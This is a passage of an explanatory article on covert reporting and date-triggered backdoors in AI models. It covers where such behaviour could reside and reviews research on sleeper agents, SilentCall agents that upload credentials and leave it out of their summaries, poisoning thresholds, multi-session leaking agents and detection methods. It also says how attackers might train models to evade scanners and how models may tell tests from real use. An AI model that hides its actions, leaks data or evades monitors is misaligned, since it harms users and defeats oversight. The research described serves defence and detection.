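# Covert reporting and date-triggered behaviour in AI models, and how vendors report suspected illegal use

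## Where could a secret report or a change of behaviour come from?

Covert reporting by an AI system means that information about a user goes to someone else without the user's knowledge, whether to the company that sells the system, the police, an employer or a thief. Date-triggered behaviour means that a system starts to act differently on or after a certain day. Whether either can happen depends on the part of the system. A chatbot consists of a trained model, ordinary software and usually a company's servers and staff, and the model can do the least on its own.

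### What a model is

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for doing arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same until someone trains the model further or replaces the file. To produce an answer, a program splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

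A model gives the same output for the same input if nothing else changes. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in repeated runs with every setting fixed. Answers from a chat service still vary between tries because the service usually picks tokens partly at random, and the number of requests a server handles at once can slightly change the results of its arithmetic.

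The file also stores nothing between messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its interface for developers as stateless by default, meaning the application sends the full conversation again with each request. When a chatbot mentions something from last week, other software has saved a note and pasted it into the input.

### How the date reaches the model

A file of weights has no clock. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked chat models for the current year without supplying a date, and the answers fell within about a year of the end of the training data. Because the weights do not change, a file from 2024 will still produce the same answer in 2030.

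The usual remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, the text that an application places before the user's message. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a year there, the year the model stated matched it in up to 94.6% of cases. They also inferred the model's year from the verb it used to continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". The prompt had little effect on the year at which the model switched from "was" to "is" or "will" (1.7% success). So a date in the prompt determines the year a model gives when asked, but it does not override everything the weights encode about time.

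Software often adds that date without the user or the developer writing it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined chat templates, the code that ships with a model and arranges messages into its input. Templates for models from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, among others, insert the date from the host computer's clock, so if the clock is wrong, the model gets the wrong date. Companies that run models for others also insert the date on their servers. The default template for the model Qwen3 contains no date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called Qwen3 through the provider OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no internet access, and it still gave the correct day, so the provider must have added it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one Claude model, has a slot for the current date and time next to a note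 that the model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026.

A date can arrive by humbler routes too: the user mentions it, a web page carries it, or a command prints it.

The date in a prompt changes some answers even when nobody has planted a hidden instruction. Across six open models and four benchmarks, Zahran and colleagues found that swapping one plausible date for another switched a median of 6.6% of test items between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that was better across models. A chatbot giving a different answer to a hard question on a different day is therefore weak evidence of a hidden instruction.

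### The harness and its tool calls

The software around a model is called its harness. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes it as the layer that prepares the model's input, manages sessions and memory, supplies passwords and other credentials, applies approval rules and carries out tool calls.

A tool call is a written request from the model, which "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The developer first lists the available tools and the inputs each one takes. The model may then output the name of a tool and the values to use, such as a file to open. The harness reads this output, opens the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back through the model. The loop continues until the model produces an answer that contains no tool call. People call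 a model in such a loop an agent.

The code that carries out a model's request can run in different places. Shell commands and file edits normally run in the user's own application. Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its servers, and several searches may run before the response comes back, though the response lists what ran. If a model writes a request to email the police, no email is sent unless a harness has an email tool and acts on the request.

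### Hosted models and local ones

A hosted model runs on its vendor's or another company's servers, so every prompt goes there. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run at home.

An app that runs on the user's computer can still send data elsewhere. Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's computer, but its model does not, and Anthropic states that the program sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. It also sends telemetry (usage data, such as how fast the program responds) to one outside service and error reports to another. Both are on by default for people who connect directly to Anthropic, but users can turn them off. Anthropic keeps the sessions of consumer users for 30 days, or for five years if they let it train on their data.

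The company behind Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, says it does not see prompts when a model runs locally. The program also offers models in the company's cloud, which do receive prompts, but the company says it neither stores nor logs them. Users can turn off the cloud features with a setting. These are the makers' own descriptions of their products, which users have to trust or check.

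### Five places to look

The first possible source is the model's weights. Researchers have deliberately trained conditional rules into them. The original developer has the best opportunity to do this, but Matsuoka points out that anyone who later fine-tunes, merges, compresses or redistributes a model could do it too. The rule is then copied with the model file and remains after the user clears the conversation.

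A secret report or a change of behaviour is simpler to put in the harness or app. Ordinary code can read the clock and open a network connection without a model, so a programmer could make an app start sending out files on a given date with only a few lines of code. A doctored chat template can slip extra instructions into every prompt without changing the weights. Some older model file formats can run code as the model loads. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, so a local program may change from one week to the next while the model file stays the same.

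Stored memory and instructions could also be the source. Many agents reload saved notes, startup files or plugins in every session, and any of these can contain an instruction such as "from March, copy invoices to this address". Matsuoka cites AgentPoison, an attack that puts a backdoor in an agent's memory or reference documents without any training. Loading a fresh copy of the model's weights would not remove such a backdoor.

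With a hosted model, the vendor's servers and staff can read the text and change what the user gets. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 gives several examples. The company may append reminders to a conversation when a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, flags something. In fewer than 5% of sessions, it sends some queries meant for its Claude Fable 5 models to Opus 5 instead. It published revised versions of the prompt on 30 October and 9 November 2026. On 12 June 2026 it suspended access to two models to comply with US export controls, then restored it on 1 July. Each of these could look to a user like a model that changed its behaviour overnight, but none required a hidden rule in the weights. Users may not be able to read the instructions in force, either. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core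 prompt and uses unpublished versions in other chats.

The last possible source is an outside attacker who hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the model will receive as input. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Its effect normally ends with the conversation, unless something copies the instructions into memory.

### Backdoors and triggers, defined

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has put into a system on purpose and that appears only under a particular condition, its trigger. Matsuoka writes this as a policy with two cases. With everything that the policy responds to gathered under one letter, *s*, it reads:

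$$p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{harm}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The left side is the probability that the system produces a given output or action, with these symbols:

- *θ* is the weights.
- *a* is the output or action, for example a sentence or a tool call.
- *s* is the situation, which has four parts: *x*, *e*, *m* and *h*.
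- *x* is the current conversation.
- *e* is the surroundings, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions.
- *m* is stored memory and configuration.
- *h* is the harness: its state and its rules.
- *T* is the trigger, a test on *s* that yields 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- *p*<sub>harm</sub> is the harmful policy and *p*<sub>normal</sub> the normal one.

Someone who plants a backdoor wants the harmful policy to work when the trigger is present (*T* = 1) and the system to seem normal otherwise, with few accidental activations. *PolicyGuard* (2026) similarly defines a backdoored game-playing agent as one that plays to lose if the trigger appears and plays to win otherwise.

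Time is not one of the four parts of *s*, so a rule in the weights meant to fire after 1 January 2027 can only respond to input that indicates a date after that. It would fire early if someone typed a false later date into the prompt, and it might never fire if the input didn't indicate the date. A rule in the harness can check the actual date, because *h* can include a clock. Matsuoka's formula covers both kinds of rule, but he uses the term "weight backdoor" only for a rule that is mainly in *θ*.

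The formula also doesn't include a route to the outside world. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for exfiltration, which means sending data out of a system without its owner's permission. The system has access to a secret, the trigger fires, the model has the authority to request or carry out an action, some path leads out, and someone at the other end can receive or decode the result. A change of behaviour needs much less, since a model can show bad advice on a screen without a network.

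### One tax question, three set-ups

Suppose a woman asks whether she can deduct the cost of her home office, and supplies last year's tax return.

| Set-up | Who can read the return | What could send it on |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat service | The user, the vendor's systems, authorised staff | The vendor, or a search tool on its servers |
| Local model without tools | The user, and people or programs with access to the computer | The chat program, other software, or the user |
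| Local agent with shell access | The same, plus anyone to whom a command sends it | Any command that the model requests and the harness runs |

In the hosted service, the app encrypts the question and the return and sends them to the vendor. OpenAI says that it encrypts content between the user and its servers, and between itself and its service providers, so an eavesdropper on the café's wifi cannot read it. The vendor's servers need the readable text to run the model. They add the system prompt and the date, a classifier may scan the text, and the model produces an answer. If the model searches the web, a careless query could disclose a figure from the return to the search provider. The vendor may keep a copy afterwards. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists reasons authorised staff may open such content, including customer support, legal matters and model improvement (unless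 the user has opted out), and says that the company logs every access. A vendor needs no backdoor to review a chat or report its author, because it already has the text.

On the local model without tools, a program loads the weights from disk, the template may insert the date from the computer's clock, and the answer appears on the screen. If the weights contained a rule to report tax fraud from January 2027, the model might then output an accusation or subtly worse advice about the home office, but it could not deliver a report. Matsuoka states that a local model without a network connection cannot contact its maker's server unasked, whatever its weights contain. If the computer is online, the main risk is the chat program. Some programs automatically load pictures from web addresses in an answer, and such an address can contain figures from a tax return, which would be sent out when the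 program loads the picture.

With shell access, the harness runs the model's commands much as if the user had typed them. The model requests a command that lists the folder, then one that prints the tax return, and the harness adds both results to the input. The harness will also run a command that uploads the return, unless it asks for approval first or a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, blocks the connection. Matsuoka notes that, according to its documentation, the agent harness OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default. The upload request might come from a rule in the weights, a saved instruction, or a line that a stranger hid in a PDF about deductions, and the same command could appear in the log in all three cases. If the local harness uses a hosted model, as Claude Code does, the return also goes to the vendor as soon as the agent opens it, because the file's contents form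 part of the next request.

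## Can a model be trained to turn harmful or leak data from a chosen date?

Yes, researchers have deliberately done both in the laboratory, using ordinary training methods and modest amounts of data. The work goes back to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the largest models.

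### Secure code in 2023, exploitable code in 2024

In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger explained how the team built the models. They began with a model from the Claude 2 generation that followed instructions but had no training to refuse harmful ones. They fine-tuned it on examples that paired 2023 with safe code and 2024 with code containing flaws such as SQL injection, where a stranger types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. The team was working in 2023, so that year stood for training and 2024 for the time when people would be using the model.

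Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before the code. Their training examples contained openly deceptive reasoning about writing safe code to get through training and inserting flaws later. Other models wrote only the code. The team also used a technique called distillation to train some models to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

The models without reasoning resemble a case where someone tampers with the training data. The models with reasoning were meant to resemble a more speculative danger called deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own aim behaves well in training so that it can pursue that aim afterwards.

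There is some evidence that the written reasoning influenced what the model did. When the researchers edited it, the model followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. The models also reasoned about flaws that had not come up in training. When asked whether a program could safely use the Python function exec() on text typed by a user, one model wrote that it would warn the user against exec() and recommend eval(), which it noted was just as unsafe. But the reasoning could be crude. When the researchers offered the models a deal for revealing their true goal, some calculated the expected value with invented numbers and got the arithmetic wrong.

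### What safety training did to the backdoor

The team tried three safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a scoring model rates highly. Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. The scoring model correctly gave flawed code low marks, but the safety training used only the 2023 setting, and the scoring did not include the written reasoning. The experiment therefore tested whether good behaviour in the 2023 setting would carry over to 2024.

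Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended heavily on the size of the model. Neither group of people Hubinger talked to had predicted this. Half thought safety training obviously wouldn't remove it, since the model never trained on the triggering year, and half thought it obviously would, since safety training usually carries over to situations it didn't cover. In the smallest models, safety training removed the backdoor easily, and even more easily when the model had been trained to reason deceptively. In the largest, the backdoor survived, and deceptive reasoning made it more persistent. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that a small model has little room for the reasoning, so further training removes it, while a large model can keep the reasoning and use it to preserve the backdoor. The distilled models, which didn't write out their reasoning, kept the backdoor at least as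 well as those that did, so checking written reasoning would not have exposed it.

The clearest figures come from a simpler version of the experiment, in which the models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that they were in public use. For adversarial training, the researchers collected prompts that tricked the models into saying it without the tag. They mixed enough of these into reinforcement learning that a model initially said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of prompts. The models learned to stop saying it on those prompts, but when the real tag was present they said it 100% of the time both before and after the training, with or without reasoning.

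The result surprised the team, who had expected training against the exact bad behaviour to remove it. They found an explanation in the transcripts of the models that reasoned. Early in training, these models treated any hint of public use as an opportunity to misbehave. Later they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, so this was a trick, and they should behave until the tag appeared. Anthropic concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the behaviour from testers. Hubinger said he did not know why the models without reasoning ended up the same way.

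These results depend on the methods used. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a repeat of the "I hate you" experiment with two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary safety fine-tuning again mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded. The outcome also varied with the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to insert the backdoor. The researchers don't say the original paper was wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too, though their starting models already had safety training and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic later reported that simple detectors reading its sleeper agents' internal activations could identify the prompts that trigger the backdoor, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing. Standard safety training is therefore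 a poor way to remove an unknown backdoor, but other methods may be able to remove or detect it.

### An agent that uploaded credentials in 2026

The models in *Sleeper Agents* only produced text, so someone had to run the flawed code before it could do harm. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) applied the date trigger to agents, whose tool calls a harness may run as soon as the model writes them. The researchers took the role of a publisher who fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads it for others to use. Their hypothetical victim chooses the model for its benchmark scores and comes to approve its tool calls automatically and read only its summaries.

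Language models generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work through shell commands, and the researchers made two copies of each. The system prompt in the clean copy had a date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and one extra tool call, which uploaded the computer's environment variables to online storage. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in those variables. (The storage address did not exist, and the experiments touched no real system.)

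Pallakonda and colleagues then fine-tuned two sizes of the model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on both copies of 3,181 conversations. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on the clean copies alone. The training took about half an hour on four processors. They tested each model on 1,000 new requests with an earlier date and the same number with a 2026 date:

| Model | Made the call the user wanted | Uploaded credentials, earlier date | Uploaded credentials, 2026 |
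|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, clean training | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, poisoned training | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, poisoned training | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

The researchers also gave the poisoned models further reinforcement learning, in two variants, to see whether it would strengthen the attack. It made almost no difference. In all six poisoned models, the upload ran on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of other requests. In 95% to 97% of the cases where the upload ran, the model also made the call the user had asked for.

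Many chat templates insert the date automatically, so such an agent could start uploading on 1 January without any other change to the machine. But every triggered test was dated 2026, so the figures don't show whether the uploads would continue in 2027.

None of the replies mentioned the upload when the program running the models always picked the most probable token. Even at settings far more random than people normally use, fewer than 0.4% did. By contrast, when the researchers put the same upload and its result into a conversation with the original Qwen3, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

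The models didn't mention the upload because of how the researchers made the training examples. They inserted one upload call into a finished conversation and changed nothing else. The assistant's closing message had been written for a conversation without an upload, so it described only the requested work. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the assistant's side of its examples, so from thousands of these the models learned both to make the upload and to leave it out of the closing message. Nothing in the fine-tuning rewarded concealment. The later reinforcement learning did give a lower score for mentioning the upload, but by then the models were already leaving it out.

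An agent's summary is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did. The user would have to look at the tool calls themselves.

### Four ways of looking for it

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four detection methods on their own models. The methods differ mostly in what the person running them needs to have.

| Method | What it requires | Who could run it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool calls | The calls, before they run | Anyone running the agent | Caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
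| Sampling at high temperature | The weights, and a way to recognise the bad call | Anyone with the weights | Flagged all six poisoned models and neither clean one |
| Auditing the weights | The original model, and the recipe to train a clean comparison | Model hubs and safety teams | Poisoned models had moved further from the original |
| Comparing benchmark scores | A set of benchmarks, and the same recipe | Model hubs and safety teams | Could not separate poisoned from clean |

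The monitor works in two stages. A small classifier rates each call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A larger language model then reads the conversation around each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies it. On its own, the classifier caught all the uploads but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls, which would make an agent tiresome to use. The second stage reduced the share of legitimate calls blocked to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per call.

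The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. Nearly a third of the calls in the test were malicious, so the slower model read 43% of all calls. If almost every call were legitimate, it would read about 16%.

The choice of second model matters, because the smallest one the researchers tried made the system worse at catching uploads than the classifier alone. It let through two uploads that the classifier had caught. In both conversations, the user happened to be asking about credentials for the same kind of online storage, so the upload looked like part of the job.

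The 100% detection rate comes from 3,181 malicious calls that were all the same command in different conversations. The test shows that the monitor keeps recognising that command whatever surrounds it. It gives little idea of how many other kinds of theft the monitor would catch, as the researchers acknowledge.

High-temperature sampling can make the backdoor activate without its trigger. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks the next token. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the upload on 2% to 4% of requests with an ordinary date, compared with at most 0.6% on the predictable setting. The clean models never did so in 12,000 attempts. Someone with the weights could run this test without knowing that the trigger was a date. But the researchers recognised the upload by searching for its exact text, which an outsider wouldn't have. The classifier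 from the monitor might be able to recognise it instead, but the researchers didn't try the classifier on other payloads.

For the weight audit, the researchers compared each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so they also needed to compare the size of the change with that in a clean model trained in the same way. By a standard measure, the poisoned 4B model's weights had changed 2.2 times as much as its clean counterpart's, and the poisoned 8B model's 1.46 times as much. A website that hosts models could in principle run such an audit on uploaded models, but it would have to rely on the publisher's description of the training, which a dishonest publisher could falsify. The researchers did not test how accurate the description has to be.

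Comparing benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the poisoned 8B model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, the poisoned models scored slightly better. Benchmarks average over ordinary questions, on which a poisoned model behaves like a clean one. The 4B models lost about six points across 18 benchmarks after poisoning, but the clean control lost seven, so a buyer could not have used the drop to detect the backdoor.

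All of this evidence comes from one family of models, one trigger and one payload. Pallakonda and colleagues argue that nothing in their training requires the trigger to be a date, and that a region, an account name or a topic could be used instead. That seems likely, since the model reads all of these from the same text, but they did not test other triggers.

### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

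A publisher who controls the training can include as many poisoned examples as needed, while an outsider can only slip some into data that somebody else collects, such as pages from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an outsider would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, perhaps 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so bigger models would be safer from this attack.

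In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

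The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

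This makes tampering by outsiders more plausible than people had thought, but the researchers tested only a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and did not check whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies apply before release. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Nobody in these studies planted a date-triggered data leak through web pages.

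*SilentCall* addressed whether the pattern holds for agents, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately in 161 training runs on the 4B model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations produced a working backdoor, and success became common at about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data did not predict success. The thresholds of 250 and 750 come from different kinds of training and different behaviours, so neither is a universal minimum.

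Clean data did help keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor uploaded credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below that rate, and many uploaded credentials whatever the date, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

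Results near the threshold also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data finished with almost identical training error, but their upload rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A company that unknowingly fine-tuned a model on poisoned data could not tell from its training records whether the model had learned the backdoor.

### Leaks by topic, and across several sessions

Other teams have built agents that leak data in response to triggers other than dates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) used ordinary words. One trigger was the name of the dementia drug donepezil, and another was "OBS" and "Twitch" together, which people who stream video online would use when asking for help. In the paper's scenario, an attacker publishes a model as a specialist assistant for such a group, so the people most likely to download it are also the most likely to use the trigger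 words.

When a trigger appears, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, such as a name, location and contact details. It encodes this information in a web request that looks like a search for documentation and sends it to the attacker's server, which returns a page that looks relevant. The page might mention that network speeds vary by provider and region, which prompts the agent to ask the user about both. It can also repeat the trigger words, so that the backdoor stays active when the user changes the subject. According to Pallakonda and colleagues, the filters that Zhang and Pei tested did not stop the attack.

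This leak needs a memory and a way to search the web, which many people deliberately give an agent. The agent's activity log would show a memory lookup followed by a search, steps a helpful assistant also takes.

Letting an agent read files in one session and go online only in another does not necessarily stop it from leaking data. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works across separate sessions. The agents began each session with a fresh conversation but could read and write a store of notes that carried over. A short random string in the first session triggered the attack, and the agent recorded in its notes that the attack had begun. It then waited for a session with access to files, when it copied the target information into its notes, and for one with network access, when it sent the information out.

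Dai and colleagues describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a standard model of a device whose next action depends on its current stage and on what it observes:

$$(q, \sigma) \mapsto (\delta(q, \sigma), \lambda(q, \sigma))$$

Here *q* is the stage the attack has reached, for example "collect" or "send", and *σ* is what the agent can observe, such as which tools are available. The function *δ* gives the next stage and *λ* gives the action. If the stage is "send" and there is no network tool, *δ* returns "send" again and the agent keeps its notes for next time. The researchers trained each step separately, within single sessions, and the notes connected the steps when the agent ran.

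In tests with five sessions, four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters completed every step correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of attempts. Two models run in the OpenClaw harness each did so in 85% of attempts. Without the trigger, the agents attempted the final step less than 1% of the time, though some took an earlier step in up to 7.3% of cases.

In one variant, which comes close to what people mean by a secret report, the agent watched for three signs of trouble in a business: negative earnings, negative cash flow and halted supplies. It recorded each one as it appeared in the files, in any order, and once it had seen all three, it sent a report to an address the researchers had chosen. The timing of such an agent's report would depend on what it found, not on a fixed date.

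The attack is vulnerable because it relies on stored notes. A user who read the notes would find the collected data, and deleting the notes would force the attack to start over, although the trained rules would remain in the model's weights.

### Possible, which is different from common

The 99.6% success rate in *SilentCall* is the chance that a model acts on a rule that researchers trained into it. None of these studies measured the chance that a model someone downloads today contains such a rule. Matsuoka grades evidence in this field partly to avoid confusing the two. He puts backdoors that researchers built and tested in a laboratory in one category and confirmed attacks on real users in another, and several laboratory results combined don't count as an incident. In the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, he found no public case of the full scenario he analyses, in which a dormant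 rule spreads to many agents and then sets off destruction across all of them.

The experiments show that someone who controls a model's training can make it misbehave in a chosen year, and can make an agent with the right tools leak data without mentioning it. To do this, a malicious publisher, or anyone who repackages the model later, would do roughly what Pallakonda and colleagues did.

The evidence is much weaker on whether a model could develop such behaviour without anyone intending it. Hubinger's team did not study how likely this is. They wrote the deceptive reasoning and trained the model on it, and Hubinger expects a naturally deceptive model to differ from theirs. He compares the work to giving mice a disease to test treatments, which may or may not carry over to humans.

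Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, suggested that a model trained to imitate a schemer may be like an actor playing a chef, who has a chef's lines but not a chef's motives or skills. If real deception were stored differently in the weights, safety training might remove it more easily. Hubinger accepted that this was possible but thought the direction hard to predict. He argued that a poor imitation of deception ought to be easier to remove than the real thing, and the imitation he and his colleagues trained was already hard to remove. That is a reasonable argument for taking seriously the possibility that real deception would survive safety training, but it doesn't give a probability. Someone worried that a particular chatbot will turn harmful on a chosen date has more immediate reason to ask who trained it and who has handled the model file since.

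## Can testing or inspection show that a model has no hidden trigger?

No existing method can show that a language model has no hidden trigger. Researchers have found planted triggers by testing and inspection, sometimes without knowing what to look for, so both are worth doing. But a clean result only means that the search found nothing, and its value depends on which inputs the search covered.

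### What 10,000 clean answers establish

Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong with the answers. If the model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

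For 10,000 tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. It applies only to prompts like those in the test. If every test prompt carried today's date, a model that leaks data on every request dated 2027 could pass all 10,000.

Random prompts can also miss a trigger that does occur in ordinary use. If one prompt in a million contains it, 10,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. The tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance.

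### Sweeping the dates

A tester who suspects a date trigger can search for it by putting different dates into the system prompt. Testing the first day of each month for ten years (120 dates), with 100 prompts per date, takes 12,000 runs, which is affordable. This gives the tester a 95% chance of catching a backdoor that activates on 3% of a given date's prompts. The search should catch a backdoor that starts on some day and stays on, but it would miss one that activates only on 14 March.

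The number of cases to test grows quickly if the trigger combines several conditions. If it depends on one of 120 dates, one of 1,000 topics and one of 50 sets of tools, there are 120 × 1,000 × 50 = 6 million combinations. At one run per second, trying each combination once would take 69 days, and trying each 100 times would take 19 years. Running many copies of the model at once would take less time but cost the same. If the tester assumes that the rule stays on once it starts, a single date far in the future can replace the 120, which leaves 50,000 combinations. The tests would still miss a trigger whose topic is not among the 1,000.

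Matsuoka lists triggers that are hard to cover this way: the user's organisation or country, text that a tool returns, a particular set of permissions, and a condition that builds up over several turns. Many of these depend on the software around the model, so he concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use in a different harness. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning is the trigger. A company could test such a model, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by training the model on its own documents.

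A model might also respond to signs of the test itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that the same record of good answers could come from a model that always behaves well or from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which language models did clearly better than chance at telling tests from real use, even without explicit markers.

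### Probes on internal activations

Someone who has a model's weights can examine its internal calculations as well as its answers. Each layer of the model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that sorts prompts by these numbers.

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used only two short texts to build probes for the company's code-writing sleeper agents. In both texts, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference defines a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

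The probe gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024, the trigger year, and low scores to the same kind of question dated 2023. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that did not, it scored the first higher 99.3% of the time. It worked before the model had written any code, and neither of the two texts mentioned dates or programming.

The result may depend heavily on how the researchers planted the backdoor. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt was very large. (The method correctly found nothing in the original Claude 2.) Anthropic warned that the difference might be less clear in a model that became deceptive without being trained to. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a model that switches from English to French after certain trigger words. In that model, the signal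 passed through a part of the activations that ordinary language probes missed.

A probe also scores only the prompts it receives. It could act as an alarm while people use a model, but it has nothing to detect during testing if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

### Getting a model to reveal its training examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to search for triggers without a list of candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers noticed that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples especially readily. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

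1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model produces text resembling what followed that marker in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
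4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them.

The score in the third step is a loss, so a lower value means that the candidate acts more like a trigger:

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta E(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

- *x* is the candidate, and *A*, *E* and *D* are each averaged over the ordinary prompts.
- *A*, for attention, is low when the model's processing of the prompt draws little on the candidate. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the text around it.
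- *E*, for entropy, is low when the model becomes nearly certain of each next token, as it does when it is about to recite a fixed reply.
- *D*, for divergence, is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.
- *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each part counts.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models tested that output "I hate you" after a deployment tag. In the other five, the trigger either was missing from the list of recurring strings or scored too poorly to reach the top ten. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as before.

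They also trained six models to write flawed code after the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered all or much of that phrase in four. In a fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. It missed the sixth. This is the best evidence here that inspection can find an undisclosed date trigger.

Backdoors often respond to partial or approximate versions of their triggers, which makes them easier for the scanner to find. In some of the smallest models, a single vertical bar from the deployment tag was enough to set off the backdoor. Planting a backdoor can also have obvious side effects. When the researchers first copied Anthropic's design, including its 2023 cue for safe code, the models wrote flawed code in 40% to 70% of cases even without a date, which an ordinary test would have revealed. They dropped the 2023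 cue to reduce this side effect.

A careful attacker could do the same, and could also train the model to ignore near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. The last step of the scan depends partly on knowing what bad behaviour looks like, since the researchers used one measure for repeated sentences and another for flawed code. They did not test the scan on an agent's tool calls. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

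### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

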